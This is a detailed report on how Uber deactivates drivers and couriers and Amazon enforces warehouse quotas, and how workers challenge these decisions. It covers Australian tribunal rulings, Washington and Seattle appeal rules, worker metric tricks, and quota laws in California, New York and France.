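Ratings of a courier's service rarely raise safety questions. Complaints of sexual misconduct do, and Uber has lost some of those cases.

Zeeshan Aslam Khan delivered for Uber Eats from November 2022. In August 2024 a user alleged that he had made unwanted sexual comments and asked for money, and in July 2025 another alleged that he had asked inappropriate questions and made them feel unsafe. According to Fair Work Mate's summary of the case, Uber Eats gave him little information while it investigated. In *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), the Fair Work Commission found that the company had not followed the Code and that the deactivation was unfair. It ordered the company to reactivate him and told the parties to calculate his lost pay.

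In the Al Hussein case, Uber relied on the exception for serious misconduct. It had removed a driver who had used its app since 2016 after concluding that he had engaged in "sexually inappropriate behaviour", which he denied. According to the Fair Work Commission, Uber argued that the Code therefore did not apply and that the deactivation could not be unfair. This argument is risky for a platform that skips the steps in the Code, because if it then cannot establish the misconduct, it may have no other defence.

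The Commission most often criticizes what the platform told the worker. In a case about alleged discrimination, Uber's notice mentioned "multiple instances" without enough detail, and the company offered no evidence of what an earlier review had involved (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Another driver won although passengers had made twelve complaints, three of them central to the decision (Fair Work Mate). The Commission has also ordered the ride-hailing company DiDi to reactivate a driver (Fair Work Mate).

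A driver can win because the platform did not give him a fair chance to answer a complaint, even if the passenger told the truth, so these rulings do not establish that the complaints were false.

### Cases that drivers lost

Some drivers lose their cases, including some with long records. One had driven for Uber since June 2018 and completed more than 16,000 trips before the company removed the account over reports of substance abuse. The driver argued that Uber had not complied with the Code, but the Commission found the deactivation was not unfair (Fair Work Mate). It also dismissed a claim from a driver whom two passengers had accused of demanding payment outside the app (Fair Work Mate).

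In another case, Uber sent a driver a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025 after three complaints about driving, and deactivated the driver's account a week later. The driver called the complaints biased. Uber brought a witness to explain how it handles complaints, and the Commission dismissed the claim (Fair Work Mate).

The Anwar case went furthest. Four passengers complained that the driver had been rude and aggressive, and one complaint alleged that he had made suggestive remarks to two young women. Uber sent a preliminary notice, considered his reply and removed him on 21 September 2025. According to Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), an anonymised summary of what appears to be the same dispute, the Commission found that Uber had followed the Code. A Full Bench refused permission to appeal.

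Anwar then went to the Federal Court, which could only decide whether the bench had made a serious legal error, not whether the complaints were true. The court dismissed the case in November 2026 and ordered him to pay costs, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026). It attributed some of the misconceptions in his arguments to the language model he had used to prepare them. In July 2026 the Commission gained the power to dismiss hopeless deactivation claims, as part of a package that the government linked to a rise in applications written with AI.

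### Passenger safety

Uber says the scheme puts passengers at risk. In its best-documented example, three passengers in four months accused a driver of speeding while using his phone. According to Uber's records, he had driven at 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. He denied it, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested that the passengers had been drunk.

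The Commission ordered Uber to reinstate the driver (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). Commissioner Stephen Crawford noted that none of the passengers had given evidence and thought they might have "taken a dislike" to him. He also found that Uber had not produced enough raw driving data to support its speed figures, and had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to respond properly.

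The suggestion of dislike is not very convincing, because three passengers who presumably did not know one another made similar complaints within four months, which is stronger evidence than any one complaint. The point about the data is better. A phone can record speed, so with adequate location data, which Uber controlled, the Commission could have checked the figures without hearing from any passenger.

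Sexual harassment in a car usually leaves no such record. The driver and passenger are often the only witnesses, and the passenger may be afraid to testify against someone who knows where she lives. Uber accuses the commissioner in the speeding case of disregarding the risks of revealing complainants' identities. But an accused driver cannot answer a complaint without knowing roughly when the incident happened and what he allegedly said. These details may identify the passenger even if the platform withholds her name.

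Platforms also have good reason to take unproven complaints seriously. Newser's *Uber Drivers Often Stay on the Road Despite Accusations* (2025) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that, in Uber's own data, drivers with earlier reports of sexual misconduct were far more likely to commit a serious assault. Many of them had kept driving. *Uber hits a speed bump over alleged mistreatment of female passengers* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in Australia the law firm Slater and Gordon is investigating a possible class action over Uber's response to women's reports of assault and harassment. Uber could therefore face claims from drivers if it acts on a complaint and from passengers if it doesn't.

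The conflict would remain even if every platform investigated carefully. Civil tribunals normally ask whether something is more likely than not to have happened. Suppose a commissioner puts the chance that a driver harassed a passenger at 40%. The allegation would fail, but few people who knew this would get into the car. If platforms could remove every driver with a 40% chance of guilt, though, six in ten of those drivers would lose their work for something they had not done.

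The limited remedies make this harder. In ordinary unfair dismissal cases the Commission can, and usually does, award compensation without reinstating the employee. Of the 33 dismissals it found unfair in the last quarter of 2025, six led to reinstatement and 24 to compensation, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. But it can award a deactivated driver money only if it also orders reactivation. A commissioner who thinks Uber treated a driver unfairly but has doubts about passenger safety must therefore either reactivate the driver or give him nothing. Allowing compensation alone would give the commissioner a third option, although platforms could then pay to get rid of drivers they had wrongly accused.

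Uber has appealed against the speeding decision and asked the Commission to suspend the reactivation order in the meantime. It has also raised concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator and wants the federal government to change the law. Its head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, argues that platforms must be able to act on "patterns of concerning behaviour". Uber objects to other recent reinstatements too, including that of a driver who faced 16 misconduct claims, among them sexualised comments and causing a crash. Michael Kaine, the TWU's national secretary, replied that Uber should invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". Better investigations would make some of these cases easier to decide, but they could not supply a second witness where there was none.

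### How many cases there have been

The Commission's quarterly report gives the number of unfair dismissal claims but not the number of deactivation claims, which can be roughly estimated from file numbers. Hotak's first application, on 9 April 2025, was number 38, and his second, on 24 April, was number 53. Khan's was number 185, and since he lost his account on 29 July, he should have applied by about 19 August. If the Commission numbers these files consecutively, it received around 185 applications in the first six months, including repeat applications from some drivers, like Hotak.

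This is more than the "dozens" of claims mentioned in the April 2026 Guardian article *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* (Ittimani, 2026). Either number is small for a company with tens of thousands of Australian drivers, but we cannot say what share of deactivated drivers apply without knowing how many Uber deactivates.

There is no reliable count of settlements either. TWU (2025) accuses Uber of settling cases to avoid scrutiny. Settlement is the norm in dismissal cases. In the last quarter of 2025, 4,030 dismissal cases ended without a decision, while the Commission ruled on fairness in only 50.

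The published deactivation decisions are therefore a poor guide to a driver's chances. Platforms have reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which would make the remaining decisions look worse for drivers, while unions pick strong cases to take to a hearing. The decisions do give some idea of the delay. Khan waited five and a half months after losing his account, and Ayyub waited nine. That is much less than the drivers in Amsterdam waited, but still a long time to be without work from the platform.

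## Washington State's two systems for challenging deactivation

Washington State has different rules for app workers who carry passengers and those who carry goods. Ride-hail drivers anywhere in the state can appeal against a deactivation with the help of a union, which can take the case to binding arbitration. A city ordinance in force since 1 January 2025 gives couriers in Seattle a longer list of rights, but they must use the company's own procedure and then, if necessary, sue. Neither group can go to a public tribunal like Australia's.

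### Appeals for ride-hail drivers

Seattle began the first version of the drivers' scheme in July 2021, and a statewide law replaced it in January 2023. Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union all backed the state law, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Each company must agree on an appeals process with the state's driver resource center, which the Drivers Union runs under contract, and the state labour department must approve the agreement (Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-128-99100*).

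If the union and the company cannot settle a case, it goes to a panel that includes a neutral member whom both sides accept. The panel decides whether the company had just cause for the deactivation, so it reviews the merits as well as the procedure. Its decisions are binding, and it can award back pay.

Uber signed the first agreement, which covers about 35,000 drivers. They can appeal if they lose access for three days or more, but not if the reason was sexual or other harassment, assault, discrimination, fraud, or driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs (GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*). The agreement therefore excludes the kind of misconduct complaint that has caused the most trouble in Australia. If Uber alone decided how to classify a complaint, a driver falsely accused of assault would lose their work with no appeal.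 State rules require each agreement to include a quick way of deciding which cases are eligible, so a driver may be able to dispute Uber's classification.

*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union handles a case. A field representative interviews the driver, often in the driver's first language, and collects screenshots of messages and earnings. The union's lawyers then ask the company for its reasons and try to negotiate. Most cases settle before arbitration. One organiser compared the aim to "a night court" that can deal with many people quickly.

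More than 1,400 drivers have got their accounts back through the city and state schemes combined, and drivers have recovered about $3.5 million, but neither figure comes with a count of appeals. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington evaluation of the city scheme, found that about 80% of the drivers the union assisted were able to return. If that rate held across both schemes, 1,400 reactivations would mean roughly 1,750 cases. The rate covers only drivers who qualified for the union's help, so it does not mean that 80% of all deactivations were mistakes.

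Drivers who won had waited a median of 111 days. Payments averaged $2,500 per reactivated driver. When a company did not supply a driver's earnings, the city's rules set lost pay at $200 a day, and at that rate $2,500 covers less than two weeks. Many drivers work part-time and would have lost less, but it seems likely that a good number accepted reactivation with little or no back pay.

### Calculating lost wages with FareShare

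A driver's claim for lost pay starts from average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 84 days made $100 a day, so a claim for 111 days without access would be $11,100, plus 12% interest. Some deactivated drivers cannot open the app to look up their earnings. Union staff used to photograph the driver's screen week by week and type the numbers into a spreadsheet.

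Rao and colleagues built FareShare to do this automatically. They studied the union's work for six months, then ran a three-month trial starting on 31 December 2024. A driver links an Uber or Lyft account, and an outside data service copies the trip history. A union lawyer then enters the date of deactivation and receives a report to use in arbitration.

In the trial, 122 users connected 178 accounts. Collecting a driver's earnings took about 2.5 minutes instead of 25, and preparing the report took two minutes instead of two to three hours. The earlier times are based largely on staff's memories, and part of the time saving was only potential. Field representatives kept taking screenshots because the lawyers wanted more than one source of evidence.

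The tool failed to retrieve data from 35 accounts, or one in five, and most of the failures involved Uber. Some drivers were also alarmed when Uber emailed them a security warning about a login from the wrong city. Nobody on the union's staff could fix technical faults, so the lawyers sometimes gave up on the tool.

When it worked, the lawyers could check the company's records against the driver's own. In one dispute, a company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the location data confirmed where it took place. These drivers got usable trip data by logging in, while the Amsterdam drivers had to sue for it. But trip data does not include the company's reasons for closing the account. The study also did not measure whether drivers won more often, recovered more money or returned to work sooner.

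### Seattle's rules for couriers

The Seattle ordinance applies to companies with more than 250 gig workers (Courthouse News Service, *Uber, Instacart challenge Seattle gig worker law at Ninth Circuit*, 2025). It protects couriers and other app-based workers, but not ride-hail drivers. A worker must have done at least 25% of their recent work in Seattle, unless the incident that led to the deactivation happened there.

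The company must first publish a policy that is specific enough for workers to know what could cost them their account. The policy must be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". The text of the ordinance, which the appeals court printed with its ruling in the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test. A company may not deactivate couriers over:

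- their hours or availability
- the offers they turn down
- offers they cancel with good cause
- contacting the company
- what they say about pay or working conditions
- asserting their legal rights
- customer ratings alone
- a background check or driving record, except in cases of egregious misconduct or where another law requires it

The rule on ratings would probably have helped Umair Ayyub, the Uber Eats courier in Canberra, but it bars only policies based "solely" on an aggregate score. The Ninth Circuit reads this as allowing a deactivation if the company has also reviewed customers' comments. That is weak protection when customers leave no comments, as often happened in Ayyub's case.

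Before closing a courier's account, the company must investigate fairly and be able to show that the violation more likely than not occurred. It must treat similar cases alike and consider the courier's work history. It must then give 14 days' notice that describes the specific incident and includes every record it relied on. The courier can normally keep working until the notice period ends.

A company can deactivate a worker immediately for "egregious misconduct", such as endangering or threatening a customer, or deliberately causing economic harm. It must then normally finish its investigation within 14 days. The city's compromise differs from the state agreement with Uber, under which a driver deactivated for assault cannot appeal.

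A courier has 90 days from the notice to file a challenge with the company, and can sue once the company replies or 14 days have passed (Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*). A courier who files on the first day of the notice period should therefore have an answer around the time the account closes.

### What the city cannot enforce until June 2027

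Until 31 May 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, which enforces the ordinance, cannot investigate whether a company had a permissible reason for a deactivation. It can check whether the company gave notice, handed over its records, answered the challenge and did not retaliate. The office's *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?* lists a fair investigation by the company among the rights the office can enforce only from June 2027.

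Suppose a customer falsely reports that a courier never delivered the groceries. The company sends the deactivation notice and records on time, and the records include the courier's photograph of the bags on the right doorstep. It still rejects the courier's challenge within 14 days. The city can do nothing about the mistake, so the courier has to drop the matter or sue. For someone who delivers a few evenings a week, a lawyer may cost more than the lost earnings.

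The city can already go beyond procedure in one way, by acting against a policy that is not reasonably related to safety or efficiency. For now, it cannot challenge a wrong decision made under a policy that meets that standard.

By March 2026, 249 workers had asked the Seattle Office of Labor Standards about the law. The office's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports that its staff had helped more than 30 of them return to work and had made companies repeat the process more than 20 times. So even limited powers can get some accounts reopened. But these are small numbers for fourteen months, and the office does not report how the repeated cases ended.

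### The free-speech challenge

Uber sued shortly before the ordinance took effect, and the grocery delivery company Instacart joined the case. They argued that the rules on written policies violated the First Amendment by forcing them to publish a statement and dictating its contents. They also called the "reasonably related" standard too vague to follow. They did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations.

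A district judge refused to block the ordinance while the case went on. On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision by two votes to one. All three judges rejected the vagueness argument and disagreed only about the free speech argument.

The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct, the closing of workers' accounts, and affects speech only incidentally. It compared the ordinance to laws against racial discrimination in hiring, which are not laws about speech even though they require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Uber and Instacart could also add a note to their policies saying that they disagreed with the city.

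The majority added that even if the ordinance did regulate speech, that speech would be commercial. A government may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial public interest and is not too burdensome. The majority held that requiring a list of grounds for deactivation met this test, and that a single webpage would be enough to publish it.

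Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. In his view, writing and publishing a policy is speech, and a company that decides which rules are reasonably related to safety or efficiency is giving an opinion, not reporting a fact. That opinion is likely to be controversial because safety and efficiency often conflict. For example, removing couriers for late deliveries may make a service more efficient but encourage couriers to speed.

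Bennett also noted that until June 2027 the city can fine a company over its written policy but not over an unwarranted deactivation, so he found it hard to see the policy rules as incidental to the ban on such deactivations. The majority answered that workers can already sue over any violation and that the delay affects only the city's fines. This is a fair reply in law, though few couriers may be able to afford to sue. Instead of striking the ordinance down, Bennett would have had the district court reconsider whether to block it, this time treating the policy rules as a regulation of commercial speech.

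The outcome matters outside Seattle because other American laws that make companies publish their grounds for deactivation could face the same objection. Uber and Instacart have asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. In June 2026 the city opposed the request, arguing that the companies were trying to turn an ordinary worker protection law into a speech case (Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). The request still appears to be pending. The March ruling decided only whether to block the ordinance for now, so the companies could still win the lawsuit.

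### Drivers elsewhere in the United States

No federal law covers deactivation, and most existing rules are recent or in dispute. A 2024 Colorado law requires companies to disclose their appeals procedures and provides for an organisation to represent drivers. New York City banned Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation, but a federal court blocked the ban. Unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block (Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

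California's Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based drivers, already requires an appeals process. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had failed to provide one (Wallace, *USA*, 2026). Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that lets drivers unionise and is a step towards an appeals process.

In *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, Walk-Morris (2026) interviewed Gregory Hardin, a driver who wants such protection. He says Uber flagged his account because he had logged in from a new iPhone, and closed it two weeks after he bought the phone. If his account is accurate, the Washington drivers had some reason to worry about Uber's login warnings.

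Figures on how many drivers get their accounts back vary widely. In New York, the legal aid group AALDEF surveyed 341 deactivated drivers, 154 of whom had appealed to Uber directly or through the Independent Drivers Guild, which handles appeals. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* includes both AALDEF's figures and those published by the guild. Walk-Morris gives city data for Chicago.

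| Source | Drivers counted | Share who got their accounts back |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington evaluation | Drivers the union assisted in Seattle | about 80% |
| Independent Drivers Guild, New York | Cases the guild opened in one year | 90% |
| AALDEF survey, New York | Uber drivers who had appealed | about 5% |
| City data, Chicago | More than 30,000 drivers removed | under 4% |

Much of the gap exists because the sources cover different groups of drivers. Chicago's total includes drivers who never appealed and drivers whom the companies were right to remove. The guild counts only the cases it opened, and may turn weak ones away. A survey of deactivated drivers is likely to miss people who are already back at work. The guild's president, Brendan Sexton, suggested that fraudulent responses had also misled the survey's organisers. But his own figure of more than 4,000 reinstatements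 in a year means the companies removed thousands of New York drivers and later agreed to take them back.

In Chicago, alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026), though the data do not separate real fraud from mistakes. One driver whom Uber had wrongly deactivated credits the station's reporters with helping her return to driving. Uber's agreement in Washington excludes fraud from its appeals process, so a similar process might not have helped her.

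Uber and Lyft let drivers ask for a review of a deactivation. When they receive a safety report, they close the account while they investigate, which protects passengers but leaves an innocent driver without work. Camiel Irving, Uber's head of US mobility, described the Washington agreement as "a clear and equitable path to appeal" (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*). Drivers campaigning elsewhere want an independent body to decide appeals. Neither company shared recent deactivation figures when Capital & Main's *Striking Back* covered the drivers' protest. Seattle now requires delivery companies to send the city quarterly data, and Colorado's law also calls for regular reports.

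## Amazon's warehouse quotas

An Amazon warehouse worker who gets a mistaken warning, unlike a deactivated driver, works in the same building as a manager who can correct the record. But even if the manager withdraws the warning, the worker faces the same target the next day. Several American states have passed laws on the targets themselves, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, has challenged the measurements behind them.

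### From scans to a rate and idle time

Shelves, containers, products and workers' badges in these warehouses carry barcodes. Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, which ties every later scan to them. To pick an item for an order, a worker scans a container, the item's location and the item. The software counts how many items each worker completes per hour, which workers call their "rate".

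*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon workers in the United States, found that members of online forums quoted a standard of more than 200 items an hour for new pickers and 420 in peak season. This allows under 18 seconds per item for new pickers and under nine in peak season.

The software also times the gap between scans. If the gap exceeds a set limit, it counts as "time off task", Amazon's name for idle time. The limit seems to vary. Workers in the study put it at two to five minutes. Long's *Amazon relaxes a warehouse rule, also will no longer test for pot* gave five minutes as a common figure in 2021, and Amazon's French warehouses have used ten.

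A jammed conveyor, a trip to the toilet and a chat with a friend all leave the same gap between scans. Jobs that involve no scanning, such as clearing empty containers or training a new colleague, also look like idle time unless someone types a code into the system.

Breaks can also count against the rate. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that the software made no allowance for a 15-minute break. With a target of 200 items an hour, a worker who takes one such break in four hours has to pick 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour.

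A low rate or too much idle time can lead to a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. One worker said that reaching 99.6% of the target still counted as underperforming if the manager did not accept the excuse.

### The Baltimore dismissals

The best-known evidence of how Amazon dismissed people for low productivity is a letter dated 4 September 2018. A worker had complained about his dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, and the letter is the reply from Amazon's outside lawyer. The technology site The Verge obtained it, and *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made it public.

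The lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity targets. She also wrote that Amazon's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors".

Amazon put the number of full-time workers fired this way at about 300. The site had about 2,500 full-time workers when Lecher wrote, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*. The firings therefore equaled 12% of that workforce over roughly thirteen months, or 11% a year. The site presumably replaced the people it lost, so more than 2,500 would have worked there over the period, and the share fired would be below 12%. The figures don't show how many of the 300 had been slow and how many had a faulty record.

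Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. In CBS News's *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the company said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon said its own lawyer had made an error, which it was trying to correct with the labor board.

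The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. According to KUOW's summary of the letter, managers asked workers about absences every day and could stop a warning if they accepted the answer. The accounts differ on the last step, after a worker had built up several warnings. The lawyer was defending a dismissal, and it helps an employer to show that it applied the same rule to everyone. Amazon's press office was responding to the charge that the company fired people by robot, so it had reason to stress the managers' role. As with Uber's risk team, the best evidence would be how often managers stopped a proposed dismissal, but the press reports don't give that figure.

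Leaked documents from Amazon's Canadian warehouses describe a system called ADAPT that "automatically" identifies workers for "termination", according to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*. Identifying a worker still leaves room for a manager to refuse the dismissal.

### What Amazon changed in 2021

In June 2021 Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's consumer business, told US staff that the company would average idle time over a longer period. In *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer*, Clark described the idle-time measure as mainly a way to find faulty equipment and bad processes, and only secondarily a way to identify underperforming workers. Long notes that a month earlier a state regulator had found a "direct connection" between Amazon's pace of work and its high injury rates.

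Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day, because a 40-minute gap on one of five shifts becomes eight minutes a shift, but it doesn't help someone whose unscanned work goes unrecorded every day. Clark did not say how long the new period was or how much idle time would still lead to discipline, and he announced no change to the rate.

Amazon's description of the rate has also changed. In 2019 the company told Lecher that it changed rates only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting their goals. By 2024 it said it had no fixed quotas. Its spokesperson Maureen Lynch Vogel told CalMatters (2024) that Amazon judges each worker over a long period against the performance of the whole site, and takes order volumes and staffing into account.

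Comparing workers with the average can be fairer than holding them to a fixed number. If a conveyor fails and slows everyone down, the average falls too, so the failure doesn't make anyone look slow. But if everyone works 10% faster, the standard also rises by 10%, and workers cannot know at the start of a shift how fast they will need to be.

### Challenging a record inside the warehouse

A worker with unexplained idle time normally has to account for it to a manager, who can clear the record. This takes minutes, while a case at Australia's tribunal can take months. The manager may also have seen what caused the idle time, such as a stopped conveyor.

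The outcome of a dispute depends heavily on the manager. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that managers sometimes believed an explanation for a 20-minute gap and sometimes gave a verbal warning for it. Another had worked through an hour that the system recorded as a break, and got the record corrected thanks to what he called a decent relationship with management. Managers can edit the records themselves, and those who can improve their own figures by doing so are poor judges of a disputed entry. One worker said that some managers hid hours for this reason.

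Amazon says workers can appeal against dismissal, according to *Fired by code* (2019) on the blog World of Weird Things. The company also says staff can review their performance whenever they wish and ask a manager if they cannot find the information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon warehouses in Inland Empire are fined $6 million* (2024). The objections that workers describe in the study concern gaps and errors in the record, and no worker describes getting a target lowered.

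A warehouse worker, Brown (2021), complained to a US Senate committee about the pace of work itself, saying that pausing to wipe off sweat could lead to a write-up and that people often ran to the toilet and back in under two minutes.

### Work games

Many workers who cannot change a target find ways to beat the measurement. Cheon and Erickson studied these "tricks" through two years of ethnographic research by Cheon. She began in September 2020 by reading three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, for two to three hours a week. In two later periods, the last in May and June 2022, she spent at least twenty hours a week there. She also collected a year of posts, read union material and attended a union event.

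She then interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for 81 minutes on average. Six were pickers, six stowed items on shelves and four packed orders. They had worked for Amazon for six months to five years, and 13 of them were in their twenties. Many others refused to talk, often because of confidentiality agreements or because they suspected she worked for Amazon. The researchers coded the notes, posts and transcripts line by line and compared them to find common themes.

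Not all the workers learned on their first day that the system was tracking them, and some worked it out from a manager's remark or from the forums. Nearly all said it often recorded their work wrongly. They also complained that it gave too little credit for heavy or awkward items. Several felt managers treated them as numbers, and two who had helped run a shift admitted they had started to see colleagues the same way.

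Their tricks mostly exploited the gap between a scan and the work it stands for:

- A picker with a spread-out route logs out for five minutes, so that the system gives the route to someone else.
- A picker prints the barcodes for items and shelves and scans them while standing still.
- A stower with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten away together.
- A picker processes chocolate bars first to build up a high rate before fetching popcorn machines.
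- A worker asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for them during a toilet break.

Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks using the idea of "work games", which the sociologist Michael Burawoy developed in the 1970s. Burawoy worked in a factory where machine operators competed to beat their quotas and earn a bonus. The game relieved the operators' boredom and gave them some control, but by playing, they accepted its rules and produced more for their employer.

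The two researchers distinguish three kinds of resistance. In "active consenting-resistance", the most common, workers accept the target and use flaws in the tracking to meet it, as with the printed barcodes. In "passive consenting-resistance", they break a rule unnoticed while keeping their rate up, for example by sitting on a case of water. "Non-consenting resistance" means avoiding the work altogether, for example by clocking in with a false location.

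The tricks give individuals some relief but can make things worse for their colleagues. The picker who logs out passes the bad route to someone else. If Amazon compares workers with one another, a stower who inflates his recorded speed makes honest colleagues look slower. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action and suggest that individual tracking and Amazon's opposition to unions may explain why.

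A sample of sixteen people recruited from forums cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers interviewed no managers and did not observe work inside a warehouse, so the study records what workers believe about the software. Most of the observation took place before California's quota law came into force.

### Quota laws in California and New York

California passed Assembly Bill 701 (AB 701) in 2021, after news investigations and campaigners linked high injury rates at some Amazon warehouses to demands for speed. The law defines a quota as a speed or amount of work that a worker must reach within a set time or risk discipline. Employers may still use quotas, but must put them and the possible penalties for missing them in writing, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*.

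California's AB 701 bars employers from enforcing a quota that stops workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Toilet time includes the walk there, which can be long in a building the size of several football pitches. Employers also may not discipline workers for missing an undisclosed quota, so a worker can defend against a write-up without proving that the required speed was unreasonable. AB 701 does not settle how far software may decide a dismissal. California took up that question in 2026 with a rule that a person must corroborate the software's output.

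New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act followed in 2023. The table draws on California's guidance and on three accounts of the New York law: Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect* (2023), the Teamsters' *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act*, and a client alert from the law firm Vorys.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
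| Employers covered | 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across the state | The same |
| Written notice of the quota | When hired | When hired, and within two days of a change |
| Speed data a worker can request | Their own, for 90 days | Their own and the aggregate for similar workers at the site, for 90 days |
| Deadline for the employer | 21 days | 14 days |
| Presumption of retaliation | If the employer penalises a worker within 90 days of a request or complaint | The same |
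| Penalties | $750 for withholding requested records; $100 per missing notice in the Amazon case | Up to $1,000, then $2,000, then $3,000 per violation |

The aggregate data could matter most at a company like Amazon, because a worker judged against her colleagues cannot check the result from her own numbers alone. But New York workers cannot sue under the law, so they depend on the state to enforce it. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* lists New York, Oregon and Washington among the states with rules similar to California's. Washington also requires extra pay when an unlawful quota makes a worker miss a break, according to its Department of Labor & Industries.

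In May 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give written notice of quotas at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 violations, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. KQED reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, which makes the fine about $2,000 per worker.

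Amazon argued that it needed no quota system because it compared workers with their peers. The law does refer to a "specified" speed, and a company cannot easily specify in advance a speed that depends on other workers. But Carrie Stone, who works at Moreno Valley, says her manager wrote her up for missing the target by 1%, though she did not know that day's target. A manager needs a number to calculate a 1% shortfall, so Amazon could at least disclose that number and how it arrives at it. Amazon appealed the penalties, and CalMatters expected the case to take years.

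### The French fine over scanner data

CNIL inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019. In December 2023 it fined the company's French logistics business €32 million, partly over three measurements from workers' scanners. The "stow machine gun" flagged when a worker storing items scanned two of them less than 1.25 seconds apart. Another measurement recorded when a scanner was inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third covered the time just before and after breaks.

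On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three were lawful. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of court rulings, reports that the court found they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude too far on workers' privacy, health and safety. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court saw the 1.25-second flag as a way to find storage errors, not as pressure to work faster. The flag might also catch the stower with the ten books.

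The court still upheld €15 million of the fine, because Amazon had kept all its productivity and quality indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each one for that long. Amazon had also not contested other breaches, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for video surveillance.

Deleting records sooner protects workers' privacy, but it can also destroy the evidence they need to contest a warning. California gives workers a right to 90 days of their own speed data, partly so that they have this evidence. A company could protect both privacy and evidence by deleting most records early and keeping those behind any warning until the time to challenge it has passed.

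### Whether disclosure has changed anything

The available figures do not show that disclosing quotas has reduced speeds, injuries or dismissals. CalMatters calculated from federal data that Amazon's Moreno Valley warehouse had 6.3 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2023 and its Redlands warehouse had 8.9, compared with an average of 4.8 across California's warehouses. These rates are high, but identifying a trend would require figures from before 2022. According to the state, Amazon had also failed to give the required notices at both sites, so the rates there do not show what happens when a company gives them.

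There is more evidence that some employers now disclose their quotas. The labor commissioner's office made nearly 100 site visits, cited four other employers and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive notices as a result. It received 168 complaints in 2022, when the law covered more than 1,100 workplaces. Amazon claimed in 2019, before any of these laws, that dismissals over productivity were falling.

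Disclosing quotas probably does little to slow the work. An employer can disclose a demanding quota and keep it, provided workers can still take their breaks and follow safety rules, and some workers may push harder once they know the number. In a December 2024 report, the Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labor, blamed Amazon's high injury rates on its pursuit of productivity and its failure to provide a safe environment. If that is right, the limits on quotas matter more for injuries than the notices do. The notices are more likely to affect discipline, since employers can't lawfully punish workers for missing a quota they weren't told about.

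The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could compare injury rates at similar warehouses before and after each law took effect. They would need the companies' own records to compare work speeds and dismissals.

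## California's rule that a person must corroborate the machine

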